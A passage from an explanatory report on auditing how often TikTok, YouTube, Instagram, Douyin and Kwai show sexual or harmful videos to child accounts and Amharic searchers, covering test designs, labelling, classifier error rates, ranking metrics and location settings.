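A platform may already have fixed its responses to old queries. This design avoids that problem because Global Witness recorded whatever TikTok offered, so TikTok could not have passed just by blocking a list of old phrases.

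In May 2026 People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, published a test that used almost the same set-up, with four UK accounts registered as 13-year-olds, reset phones and Restricted Mode. The searches were for hashtags linked to weight loss, eating disorders, depression and self-harm, so the results don't show whether TikTok's second fix stopped the sexual suggestions.

### How much of "harmful" is sexual?

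Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, compared children with adults. They created 20 accounts, half as 13-year-olds and half as 18-year-olds, to study the short-video feeds on TikTok (the "For You" page), YouTube (Shorts) and Instagram (Reels).

Some accounts only scrolled, watching 300 videos for about 20 seconds each without liking or searching for anything, and skipping any that were not in English. Others also watched 300 videos but stopped twice to search. After the first 100 videos, they searched for ordinary words such as "football" and "make-up", and looked briefly at the first ten results. After the next 100, they searched for riskier terms, such as "fake ID". The Instagram accounts only scrolled, because searches on Instagram's website mostly return profiles.

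The study used two accounts for each combination of platform, age and method. It reports a total of 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts with 300 videos each would make 6,000. The published percentages also fit 600 videos per pair of accounts, so 3,000 may be the total for each age.

In the best-known result, 15% of the videos YouTube showed to the 13-year-old accounts during scrolling were harmful, compared with 8.17% for the 18-year-old accounts. That is about 90 videos compared with 49. The first harmful video appeared after an average of three minutes and six seconds, around the tenth video.

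Eltaher and colleagues define "harmful" very broadly, combining the three platforms' own rules into one list that includes hate speech, violence, dangerous challenges, eating disorders, gambling, misinformation and spam. They rated each harmful video as low, medium or high in severity. Videos rated low included stand-up comedy about political revolutions and a parody of a controversial podcaster. None of the harmful videos that YouTube showed to the scrolling 13-year-olds were rated high, and only about three were rated medium.

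Most sexual videos would fall under "sensitive and mature themes", but so would gore, animal cruelty and car crashes. The researchers say the category contained "some sexually suggestive content" but don't say how much. The table's figures combine all three severity levels.

| Platform and method | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 18 | Sensitive and mature, age 13 | Sensitive and mature, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
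| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

At most 5 percentage points of YouTube's 15% result came from the category that includes nudity, and the sexual share was probably well below that. A few more sexual videos could be among those labelled as abuse or as a risk to child safety, which together made up another 2 points. (The categories add up to 18.5%, not 15%, so the researchers probably counted some videos more than once.) The study therefore doesn't show that 15% of what YouTube shows to children is sexual.

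The difference between the ages is also less certain than it looks. On Instagram, the adults got more sensitive and mature videos than the children, and so did the adults on YouTube who searched. For their first 100 videos, the YouTube accounts that later searched did exactly what the scrolling accounts did, yet only 7% of their videos were harmful, for both ages. The scrolling accounts may have been shown more harmful videos later, since their 15% covers 300 videos. But two pairs of accounts with the same age and behaviour may have had very different feeds, in which case the gap between 15% and 8.17% could be chance.

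Searching for ordinary words barely changed the share of harmful videos in the YouTube feed for 13-year-olds. It was 7% before any search, 6.5% after the ordinary searches and 10.5% after the riskier ones. Each stage covered 200 videos, so the rise from 7% to 10.5% is about seven videos. These percentages describe the feed, not the search results, so they don't measure how often an ordinary search returns a sexual video.

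YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the 13-year-old accounts, and the researchers, acting as the parent, chose the least restrictive setting. That setting is realistic for a child whose parents pay little attention, but a child with stricter settings would presumably see fewer sexual videos.

A larger experiment in April and May 2023 used 396 profiles on the same three platforms, many more than two per group. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds with mental health difficulties. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results. Thirty-two people rated the short videos, and the average score for "problematic" was 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no rater objected) to 1 (all raters objected). "Problematic" covered both nudity and violence, so this study doesn't give a rate for sexual videos either.

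### Ten clicks from a toddler's video

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019), written in the aftermath of the Elsagate controversy, reported that a toddler on YouTube has a 3.5% chance of coming across an inappropriate video within ten clicks. Eltaher and colleagues still cite this figure in their 2026 paper.

One test used a random walk, a path where chance decides each step. A program searched for something suitable for toddlers, such as Peppa Pig, and opened one of the top ten results. It then clicked on a recommended video at random, then on one of the videos recommended beside that, and so on for up to ten clicks. Software judged whether each video was appropriate, and 3.5% of walks included at least one video it judged inappropriate.

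The chance of a bad walk is much higher than the chance that any one video is bad. If each of ten videos has the same chance p of being inappropriate, independently of the others, then the chance of meeting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A 3.5% chance per video would mean that 30% of walks reached an inappropriate video. Since only 3.5% of walks did, the chance per video was about 0.36%, or one in 280. This is close to the rate the researchers' software found in a much larger collection, where it marked as inappropriate 0.45% of the 154,957 videos gathered from ordinary children's keywords. It marked 1.05% of the 233,337 videos gathered from keywords linked to Elsagate.

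The formula is only a rough guide, because the risk was not the same at every click. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), a thesis that covers the same walks, reports that most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the first step and fewer after that. A toddler was therefore most likely to meet a disturbing video soon after searching, and was fairly safe after the first few clicks.

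By the same arithmetic, a child who took one such walk every day for 30 days would have about a 66% chance of coming across at least one inappropriate video, if the walks were independent. Real children rewatch their favourites, so their walks are not independent, and the true figure could be much lower.

Here too, "inappropriate" covers much more than sexual content. For videos aimed at children aged one to five, it included sexual hints and nudity but also swearing, children hitting each other, frightening sound effects and scenes of injections. For other videos, it meant material that US film ratings would keep from unaccompanied under-17s. The study doesn't separate out the sexual videos. The software correctly classified 84.3% of the videos that people had labelled, so its error rate is large compared with the share of videos it marks as inappropriate, which is under one in 100.

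Random clicking is also a crude model of how a toddler chooses videos. Small children presumably pick characters they recognise, and the makers of Elsagate videos used those characters to attract them, so a real child might have done worse than the program. But a child who stayed on the official Peppa Pig channel would have done better.

The 3.5% figure is best treated as historical, because a new set of walks might give a higher or lower one. YouTube has had to make channel owners mark videos directed at children since a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over children's privacy, according to *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025). Recommendations have also changed a great deal since then.

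### TikTok without a search box

Figueira and colleagues examined the version of TikTok for children under 13, which exists only in the United States. TikTok sends anyone whose entered birth date makes them younger than 13 straight to this version. Children can watch a feed there and like or report the videos, but they can't search, comment, post publicly or look at other users' profiles. TikTok says it works with an outside company to select the videos.

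The researchers ran 19 accounts with stated ages of 3, 7 or 11. One account collected 535 videos, and the other 18 collected about 50 each. Many videos came up more than once, so the 1,471 showings included only 485 different videos that they could identify. Two researchers watched and labelled everything.

Nine of the 485 videos (1.9%) were inappropriate. TikTok showed them 15 times in all, or 1.0% of showings. Most had background songs with sexual or profane lyrics, including some videos that TikTok had filed under pets or scenery. One displayed sexually explicit text, but the pictures were otherwise largely fine. The study doesn't count sexual lyrics separately from swearing, so sexual content made up at most 1.0% of showings.

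This is far milder than what Global Witness found. The offending songs probably got through because whoever chose the videos checked the pictures more carefully than the sound. The app also has no search box, which is a blunt but reliable protection because a child can't reach pornography through suggested searches, the way the 13-year-old accounts did.

Of the 18 smaller accounts, seven were shown one inappropriate video each. Six of those seven were in two groups of three. The accounts in each group ran at the same time, and accounts running together often received many of the same videos. TikTok may therefore have sent the same video to all three accounts in a group, which would make the three sightings a single piece of evidence. The researchers also found that age made no significant difference, but 50 videos per account is too few to detect a small one.

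The app's bigger weakness may be that children find it dull. Only 17% of the 485 videos were directed at children, and in the largest collection, about a quarter of the videos appeared at least twice. Figueira and colleagues worry that children will leave for ordinary TikTok, where they would find many more cartoons and games. Children would only have to lie about their age to switch.

### How closely do the accounts resemble children?

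A new account on a wiped phone represents a child's first few minutes on a platform. It is a good test of the default settings because no earlier activity can explain what appears, but it is a poor guide to what the child will see over the following year, when thousands of taps will have influenced the results.

An account's behavior can matter as much as its stated age. In experiments on ordinary TikTok, Martin Hilbert, one of Xue's co-authors, and others found that accounts that behaved like children received more videos meant for children. Eltaher's accounts watched every English video for 20 seconds regardless of content, which no child does, so their feeds may have been closer to an adult's. A better test would copy real children's viewing habits, with their families' permission, and use the same habits on accounts with a child's age and an adult's age.

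Platforms may also ignore the age that an auditor enters. In August 2025 YouTube introduced software that estimates users' ages and turns on protections for accounts it classifies as minors'. If it misclassifies an "18-year-old" test account this way, the auditor will unknowingly compare two child accounts, and the audit will understate any real difference between the ages. The auditor can check by trying to play an age-restricted video at the start and end of the test. If an account with an adult's age can't play it, YouTube is probably treating the account as a minor's.

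The people judging the videos are adults too. Eltaher and colleagues point out that these adults might see a video as mild when a 13-year-old would find it upsetting. Conversely, a sexual joke that worries an adult may mean nothing to a small child.

Most of these tests assume that children give their real age. An account with a stated age of 13 shows what a platform does when a user says they are a minor, which ought to be the easiest case for the platform to handle. But many children give a false birth date, and small children often watch on a parent's account. The adult accounts may better show what these children see, though an auditor would still have to use those accounts as a child would.

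## Labelling the videos and computing rates

After collecting the videos, an auditor has to label each one as sexual or not and compute a rate from the labels. A broad definition or an inaccurate classifier can double the rate for the same videos. The choice of rate also matters, because some rates don't reflect how many sexual videos a page contains and others don't reflect how near the top they are.

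### What counts as sexual

Auditors can label videos by the platform's own rules, by what local viewers find acceptable, or by how explicit the videos are.

The platform's rules are the easiest standard to defend, because the company can hardly object to rules it wrote. The auditor needs to read more than the nudity policy. Nigatu and Raji also compared the Amharic videos with YouTube's rules on thumbnails, playlists, vulgar language and misleading metadata. A sexual story read aloud over a neutral picture contains no nudity, but the vulgar-language policy covers sexually explicit narratives. Platforms revise their rules, so the auditor should save a dated copy.

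Nigatu and Raji's "sexual" label for recommended videos included some hard cases, where the rules and a viewer's reaction can differ.

| Video | Under YouTube's rules | For someone who searched for a children's show |
|---|---|---|
| Sex scene cut from a film | Forbidden if the clip isolates the sexual part; possibly allowed with context and credits | Unwanted either way |
| Animals mating in a zoo | Presumably allowed in most cases | Unwelcome to some parents, but not pornography |
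| Educational video with an explicit thumbnail | The video may be allowed, but a pornographic thumbnail is not | The thumbnail is the problem, because people see it without clicking |

If Nigatu and Raji had published a separate count for each kind of video, a reader who thinks the zoo videos don't belong could recalculate the rate without them.

A local standard is based on what people in the audience would accept. Several of the Amharic-speaking women wanted to know who decides what is harmful, and an auditor can put that question to a panel. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) offers a good model, although its subject was political. It collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, and didn't tell the labellers about the removals. Each post received ten judgements on whether it broke Facebook's rules and another ten on whether the labeller personally thought it should be removed.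 The researchers also mixed in 50 posts with known answers and excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of those right. In an audit of sexual videos, a gap between the two sets of judgements would show where local viewers are stricter or more relaxed than the platform.

A graded scale records how explicit each video is. An auditor might use 0 for nothing sexual, 1 for suggestive, 2 for openly sexual speech or writing, and 3 for nudity or sexual acts. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) used a similar approach for Amharic tweets, in which native speakers categorised each tweet and rated how hateful or offensive it was. With a graded scale, the auditor can publish a rate for each cut-off, so readers know how explicit a video had to be to count as sexual. However, raters may disagree about whether a video is a 1 or a 2.

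An audit can use all of these standards together. After opening a video, a labeller needs perhaps another half minute to note which rule it breaks, how explicit it is and whether it suits the query.

### Title, thumbnail, sound and picture

A labeller has to check a video's pictures, speech and writing, because the sexual material may be in only one of them. In the Amharic audit, it was sometimes only in the writing and sometimes only in the speech. One video showed a demonstration of a website-building service while the speech was sexual. Someone who watched it with the sound off, or who knew no Amharic, would have labelled it non-sexual.

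The auditor should also record which part of each result was sexual. Everyone who scrolls past a result sees its thumbnail and title, but only people who play the video hear its sound. The auditor can then report how many results had a sexual thumbnail or title and how many were sexual only after the video was played.

Software has the same problem. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests four AI models on the same videos with different inputs. In one version, the models get only the caption and a transcript of the audio. Another adds eight still frames, evenly spaced through the video. Only two of the models can take the whole video. If a sexual scene takes up 5% of a video, eight evenly spaced frames have only about a 40% chance of catching it.

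### How often labellers disagree

Even people who know a language and its politics well can disagree about how to label the same post. In a study of X posts about the war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, seven experts, including journalists, activists and a former content moderator, labelled possibly hateful material. They labelled 340 posts over four months, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reports that the experts at first disagreed in as many as 71% of cases. Five rounds of discussion reduced this to 40%.

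A majority vote settles disagreements faster than discussion, but it can produce different labels. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that 51% of the labels chosen by majority vote differed from those the experts reached by discussion. Discussion isn't always better, since a persuasive person can win over the others and still be wrong. But when only one member of a panel recognises a word as sexual slang, the others can outvote that person without learning what the word means.

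Labellers probably agree more easily on sexual videos than on wartime insults. Ali writes that labelling adult content typically doesn't take contextual expertise, so the 71% is mainly a reason for caution about videos that are sexual only in their words.

Agreement rates are hard to compare when studies use different numbers of labellers per item, because full agreement is less likely with more labellers. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, all five labellers agreed on only 39% of about 8,300 Amharic tweets. If each labeller independently answered a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, two would agree on 82% of items, but all five would agree on only 59%.

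Many studies therefore use Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers and allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important when sexual videos are rare. If two people each label 5% of videos sexual at random, they will agree on 90.5% of videos, nearly all of which both labelled not sexual. With the same 5% rates, a reported agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

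Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, reported an agreement score of 0.758 for whether YouTube comments in Tigrinya were abusive. Pairs of native speakers labelled 900 comments for abuse, mood and topic. They agreed on all three labels for 546 comments, and two further experts decided the other 354. A small team could use the same procedure to label a few hundred results in an audit of sexual videos.

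Some disagreement will remain, and not always because a labeller has made a mistake. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is about slurs that communities have reclaimed, reviews evidence that labellers' judgements vary with their culture, politics and experience. Two Amharic speakers might both understand a frank video about sex but disagree about whether it is advice or titillation. The auditor can keep every labeller's answer and report two rates, one counting only videos that every labeller called sexual and the other counting videos that at least one did. A tie-breaking rule also affects the rate. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* settled two-against-two ties in favour of the more serious label, which raises the share of tweets labelled hateful.

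### What software can do in smaller languages

An auditor with 50,000 videos will want software to do most of the labelling. Moderation models now cover many more languages than they did a few years ago. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions one model reported to cover 17 languages and another reported to cover 119. But much of their training material is machine-translated English safety data, which presumably contains few of the euphemisms that Amharic speakers use. The paper also cites tests in 28 languages in which models had trouble recognising harm that depends on context.

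Some models also judge pictures and text together. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one from Nvidia that covers 12 languages. It is meant for checking what people send to AI applications and what the applications answer, so an auditor would have to give it thumbnails, frames and transcripts from the videos. Producing the transcripts would require speech recognition that works in the video's language.

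For Tigrinya comments, Gaim and colleagues found that small models trained on the task were right up to 86% of the time, seven percentage points ahead of the best general models they tried. The general models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and much stronger ones have come out since early 2025, so the order may have changed. The test covered only written comments. None of these studies measured how well a model recognises sexual videos in Amharic, and a claim that a model covers the language doesn't show how well it does this. The auditor has to test the model on videos that native speakers have already labelled, in both Ge'ez and Latin script.

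### Twelve accounts on Douyin and Kwai

The largest study to rely on automatic labelling is *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covers Kwai and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The researchers looked for "potentially harmful teen videos", meaning videos that feature or target teenagers and could foreseeably harm them. Sexual material was one of eight categories.

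The researchers surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 about their habits, then set up 12 accounts to match. Three had no history and represented ages 13, 15 and 17. The other nine, three for each age, began by liking 10 to 20 ordinary videos and following 30 to 50 ordinary creators. Accounts representing 13-year-olds had a stated age of 14, because the platforms ask younger users to verify their identity. A script then fetched each account's feed without liking, commenting or searching, so the results do not measure what search returns.

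The study analysed 186,727 videos. Of these, 168,165 came from standard feeds in July, October and December 2025. The classifier flagged 10,268 of those as harmful, which gives the headline figure of 6.11%. The other 18,562 are probably 8,551 videos from a separate test of the platforms' Youth Mode and about 10,000 that the researchers gathered to build the classifier.

Sexualised images of minors made up 53.2% of the flagged videos, or about 3.3% of the whole feed. Dangerous stunts made up 16.8% and unhealthy habits such as smoking and drinking 10.4%. The rest included violence, self-injury and attempts to recruit minors for money. Zhou and colleagues call the sexual category "Child Sexual Exploitation Imagery", but it ranges from suggestive dancing to nudity, so many of these videos may be less extreme than the name implies.

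The survey has a worse labelling problem. The study reports that over 30% of the older pupils had seen such imagery, but the questionnaire asked about "soft pornography", with revealing clothing and suggestive gestures as examples, and didn't mention the age of the people shown. A pupil who had seen an adult in a bikini could therefore have ticked the box.

The flagged share fell from 14.64% in July to 2.90% in October for one account, and from 12.92% to 3.14% for another. In September, Chinese authorities had launched a campaign against harmful videos involving minors, which is a likely explanation for the drop, though two accounts are too few to rule out others. The average of 6.11% combines months with different rates, and would have been higher if the researchers had collected more videos in July.

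An account's activity affected its feed more than its stated age and gender, which made little difference. After one account opened the comments on more than 50 harmful videos without posting anything, flagged videos made up 50.68% of its feed the next day. The share fell to about 12% within a week. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only one account, and 32.16% of its feed was already flagged on the day of the test.

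The researchers found no harmful videos among the 8,551 videos in Youth Mode. Only 30% to 42% of the pupils had the mode switched on, and most of the others said they saw no need for it.

### How many of the flags were right?

Three trained people labelled 3,510 videos, half of them harmful, for the classifier to learn from. Kappa was above 0.90 for each pair of labellers. It was calculated only on the harmful half, so it seems to measure agreement on the type of harm, not on whether a video was harmful.

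The classifier is a vision-and-language model that receives the title, a transcript, any on-screen text and a series of frames. Its accuracy was 94.29% on 350 videos held back for testing. It detected 161 of the 175 harmful videos, a detection rate of 92.00%, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 175 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3.43%. Accuracy was 78.57% for a model given only the text, 72.29% for one given only the video, and 92.57% for another that combined text and video from the start. These were different models, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap, but the results support checking words and pictures together.

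A 3.43% false positive rate sounds low, and in a test where half the videos are harmful, it is. In a real feed, nearly all the videos are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. Let p be the true share of harmful videos, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The flagged share q contains the harmful videos that the classifier caught and the harmless ones it got wrong:

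q = d·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

With the study's figures, this is (6.11 − 3.43) / (92.00 − 3.43), or about 3.0%. Out of 10,000 videos, roughly 303 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 279 of them. It would also flag about 333 of the 9,697 harmless ones, so about 46% of its flags would be correct.

The test results for other settings make the headline result look even worse. For the feed, the researchers saved time by using a version of the classifier that looked at only the first ten seconds of each video. They also tried the classifier on another 1,000 videos from live feeds.

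| Source of the error rates | False positive rate | Detection rate | Truly harmful | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, full version | 3.43% | 92.00% | 3.0% | 46% |
| Main test, faster version | 4.57% | 91.43% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 1,000 videos from live feeds | 4.30% | 97.95% | 1.9% | 31% |

All these calculations assume that the classifier made mistakes as often in the feed as in the test, but there is good reason to doubt this. In a comparison of the two platforms, the classifier flagged 3.70% of videos on Kwai and 2.65% on Douyin. With the main test's error rates, the formula gives about −0.9% for Douyin, which is impossible. Even if every Douyin video was harmless, the false positive rate there can't have been above 2.65%. The harmless test videos came from accounts that had followed and liked the creators of harmful ones, so they were probably harder to judge than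 ordinary clips. The test's false positive rate of 3.43% is also based on only six mistakes, and the true rate for such videos could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

The test on 1,000 live videos may instead mean that the headline share of harmful videos is too low. Its published percentages fit only one set of counts: 478 correct flags, 22 false ones, 10 harmful videos missed and 490 harmless ones passed, which makes exactly 500 flagged videos and 500 unflagged. A random sample of the feed would have contained about 60 flagged videos, so the researchers may have picked 500 of each, though they don't say so. If they did, the 4.30% is not the false positive rate in the feed, and the useful figure is the share of flags that were right, 478 of 500, or 95.6%. In addition, 2% of the unflagged videos would be harmful ones the classifier missed, and the true harmful share would be about 7.7%.

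Hand checks could have shown how accurate the classifier's flags were, but Zhou and colleagues say only that trained annotators spot-checked its decisions, not how many flagged videos they checked or how many they rejected. The 6.11% is therefore the share of videos the classifier flagged, and the true share of sexual videos may be lower or higher. The Douyin result suggests that 3% is too low, and if the 500 flagged videos were a random selection, most of the flags were right.

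The accuracy of the flags affects the study's other findings too. Of the videos flagged on Kwai in December, 95.90% were still online about a month later, which the researchers blame on slow enforcement. But a platform has no reason to remove a harmless video, so false flags would make enforcement look worse than it is.

For an audit of search results, the safest plan is to have software screen the videos, then have people check every video it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If a sample of 300 passed videos contains no sexual ones, probably no more than about 1% of all the passed videos are sexual. When there are too many flagged videos to check, people can check a random sample of 300 to estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share that were flagged correctly.

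### Query rate, result rate and rank

The query rate, the share of queries with at least one sexual video, is easy to understand but depends heavily on how many results the auditor checks. If each result independently has a 2% chance of being sexual, 18% of queries will have a sexual video in the top 10 and 64% will have one in the top 50. A query rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the auditor also reports how many results were checked.

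The query rate is also very sensitive to false positives, because one mistake anywhere on a page is enough to count the whole query. With a false positive rate of 3.43%, a page of 50 harmless videos has an 83% chance of at least one false flag. Even at 0.3%, the chance is 14%. A query rate based on automatic labels alone is therefore not reliable enough to publish.

The result rate is the share of all returned videos that are sexual. A single error hardly changes it, and it distinguishes a page with one sexual video from a page with 12. A video that appears under 20 queries should count 20 times, because people could have come across it through any of them. The auditor can report the number of different sexual videos separately, to show how many the platform would need to deal with.

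Neither rate takes account of position. A rank-weighted rate does, by giving each result a weight that shrinks further down the page:

w(k) = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

Here k is the rank. The first result has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.39 and the forty-fifth 0.18. The auditor adds up the weights of the sexual videos on a page and divides by the total weight of all its results, which is about 12.9 for 50. One sexual video in fifth place, where Nigatu and Raji found one under "Doctor", gives a weighted rate of 3.0%. The same video in forty-fifth place gives 1.4%. The unweighted result rate is 2% in both cases.

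Four invented queries with 50 results each show how the measures differ.

| Query | Sexual videos | Result rate | Rank-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0% | 0% |
| B | One, at rank 5 | 2% | 3.0% |
| C | Twelve, at ranks 39 to 50 | 24% | 16.9% |
| D | None | 0% | 0% |
| All four | Thirteen | 6.5% | 5.0% |

The query rate is 50%. If the 12 videos under query C had been at the top of the page, its weighted rate would have been 39%, and the other two measures would have stayed the same.

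Research on search engines commonly uses the logarithm, but this is a convention, not a measurement of what people look at. It gives the forty-fifth result nearly half the weight of the fifth, which seems far too much for someone searching on a phone. In this example, query C still looks much worse than query B, though more people would probably see the single video under B. An auditor who cares mainly about what people see without scrolling can also report the result rate for the top five or ten. Auditors should choose their measures before looking at the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the most alarming one.

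### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube's violative view rate, its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, was about 0.1% in 2023. The worst query in the Amharic audit returned 12 sexual videos in its top 50 results, or 24%. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of one query's results.

Suppose people type that query 100,000 times a month, and one search in five leads to a view of one of the 12 videos. That makes 20,000 views. Suppose also that the platform has 100 billion views a month, of which 0.10% already go to rule-breaking videos. The extra views would raise the rate to 0.10002%. Even a thousand queries as bad as this one would raise it only to 0.12%. (All the figures for searches and views in this example are invented.)

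The violative view rate also leaves out explicit thumbnails that people scroll past, and videos that fit a search badly but break no rule.

The rate, like an audit, depends on accurate labels. If the true rate were 0.10%, reviewers who wrongly marked one harmless video in 1,000 would roughly double the measured rate. Reviewers who missed explicit Amharic speech would lower it. Nigatu and Raji note that it is unclear which languages YouTube's estimate covers.

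## Comparing languages and locations

An audit in one language can show that ordinary searches return sexual videos, but not whether speakers of other languages get fewer of them. Repeating the searches in another country may not answer that, because several things change at once. Suppose a woman in Addis Ababa types a singer's name in Ge'ez script on a phone set to Amharic, and her cousin in Washington types it in Latin letters on a phone set to English. If the cousin gets fewer sexual videos, the cause could be the script, the phone's language setting, the city or American law.

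### What can differ between two searches

| What differs | Example | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the query | "Doctor" in English or in Amharic | Use the same words in every place, or change only the words |
| Script | An Amharic word in Ge'ez or Latin letters | Run both and report them separately |
| Interface language | YouTube's menus in English or Amharic | Choose one setting and record it |
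| Viewer's place | Addis Ababa or London | Search from both at the same moment |
| Uploader's place | A channel that lists the United States | Record it, but not as proof of where the uploader lives |
| Local law | A video blocked in one country | Try to open each missing video from that country |

The script of a query can affect search results even when the subject stays the same. *Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which Google searches about the Holocaust returned results with substantially different themes in Cyrillic and Latin script. The Amharic audit found little difference between scripts, with sexual videos for 57% of the Ge'ez queries and 61% of the Latin ones. But with only about 30 queries in each script, a gap smaller than around 25 percentage points could be due to chance. The Latin list also mixed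 English words with Amharic ones, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of script.

According to Google's *Change language or location settings*, YouTube's location setting affects recommendations, trending videos and news, but the page doesn't mention ordinary search results. The language setting changes the menus and, where translations exist, titles and channel names. Viewers can also set a preferred language for sound, titles and descriptions, but this doesn't affect search results or recommendations, according to Google's *Watch videos in your preferred language*.

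These settings could still distort an audit's labels. Some uploaders in the Amharic study wrote a harmless description in English and an explicit one in Amharic. If an uploader did the same with translated titles, a labeller whose menus are in English might see a harmless title where an Amharic speaker would see an explicit one.

Language and place can also affect each other. In *Youtube’s safety*, Jurg, Romano and colleagues (2024) examined the information panels that YouTube adds to searches on some contested topics and to videos from certain channels. From a machine in Belgium, they checked 16 panels in all 83 of YouTube's interface languages. Every search panel they tested appeared when the interface was in Spanish, but none appeared when it was in Catalan, Basque or Galician.

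The results became harder to explain when Jurg and colleagues also changed the location. With Danish menus, a panel about the September 11 attacks appeared from Belgium but disappeared when a VPN moved the computer to Denmark. A Turkish-language panel about the Armenian genocide appeared from Belgium but not from Turkey. Changing only the language or only the location would have missed these cases. Testing every combination of 16 panels, 83 languages and about 110 regions would take 146,080 checks, so they tried only a small sample. They studied panels rather than video rankings, but an auditor of sexual videos has the same reason to record both language and location.

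An uploader may be in a different country from the searcher. When Makhortykh and colleagues searched in German about COVID and the Holocaust for their Swiss study, most of the journalism they found came from outside Switzerland, usually from Germany. An Amharic speaker in Ethiopia may likewise get videos made in London or Dubai. If those videos are sexual, the failure affects a searcher in Ethiopia, whatever country the channel lists.

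Platforms can remove a video in one country to comply with local law and leave it up in another. Local law can also change the page itself. When Nigatu and Raji set their VPN to the UK, YouTube opened with a notice about data collection and offered ways to limit it. The notice, presumably due to British privacy law, did not appear in the other four countries. An auditor has to choose an option to continue and should record the choice, because it could affect later recommendations.

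### Ways to search from another country

The most reliable way to find out what YouTube shows in a country is to go there or work with somebody who lives there, because the internet address, network and local restrictions are then genuine. Even people in the country may need a VPN, as they did in Ethiopia during the 2023 block on YouTube.

A VPN or proxy gives the auditor an internet address in the chosen country, but the auditor has to set the browser's language and clock separately. The advertised location can be wrong, so the auditor should look up where the address is before every run. Platforms may also block VPN traffic, and Jurg and colleagues could report only the tests that YouTube's bot detection hadn't stopped.

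Services that let auditors search from other places are scarce where auditors may need them most. Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, wanted to search from three South African cities. They used Amazon's cloud computers, but Amazon's only African site was in Cape Town. Nearly all the proxy and VPN companies they considered were too expensive or didn't cover the cities. The one they found pays people to share their home internet connections.

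Before that, the researchers had tried a cheaper method, giving the browser false GPS coordinates. They ran computers in Cape Town, Paris and northern California and set them all to report the same spot in Paris. If YouTube had relied on the coordinates, the three sets of results should have matched, apart from random variation. They differed, so YouTube was evidently using the internet address. The test doesn't rule out a small additional effect from the coordinates, because the researchers never varied them while keeping the address the same.

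Adding coordinates to a search through YouTube's API limits the results to videos tagged with a nearby place. It doesn't imitate a search by a viewer there. According to Google's documentation, the program sets the search radius, up to 1,000 kilometres. A search around Addis Ababa therefore leaves out videos filmed there but not tagged with a place, and it can include a video that someone in London tagged "Addis Ababa".

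The API also has a region code, which limits the results to videos that people can watch in a given country. This is closer to what an auditor wants, but Google doesn't say that it reproduces the local ranking. The default is the United States, and if an auditor chooses a country that Google doesn't support, YouTube may substitute another one. Auditors can also request results relevant to a chosen language, though videos in other languages can still appear.

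### What this means for the Amharic searches

If the coordinates worked as Google describes, Nigatu and Raji got five sets of videos, each made up of videos tagged with places near a different point, rather than the search results that viewers in the five countries would have seen. They don't mention setting a region code, so all five searches may also have used the American default.

The circles could have overlapped, but the study doesn't give the radius. Riyadh and Abu Dhabi are roughly 800 kilometres apart, so with the largest radius, a video tagged in either city would qualify for both countries.

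This filter might also explain why the researchers collected only about 31 results per search instead of 50. Many uploaders probably leave the location blank, so a search could easily run out of tagged videos.

The main finding still holds, because the sexual videos did come up for those queries. The researchers also saw the problem on the website, where the fifth result for "Doctor" was a sexual video. The number of sexual videos per query is less certain, because the filter may have removed many harmless videos and moved sexual ones up the list, or it may have done the opposite. These search data are therefore not a sound basis for comparing the five countries.

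### Sexual recommendations in five countries

The recommendations shown beside sexual videos are more useful for comparing places because Nigatu and Raji collected them from the website rather than through the API.

| Country | Connection | Share labelled sexual | Implied number of videos | Implied number of sexual videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | VPN | 45.15% | 660 | 298 |
| United Kingdom | VPN | 38.25% | 549 | 210 |
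| United Arab Emirates | VPN | 35.52% | 594 | 211 |
| United States | On the spot | 18.67% | 525 | 98 |
| Saudi Arabia | VPN | 15.78% | 1,008 | 159 |

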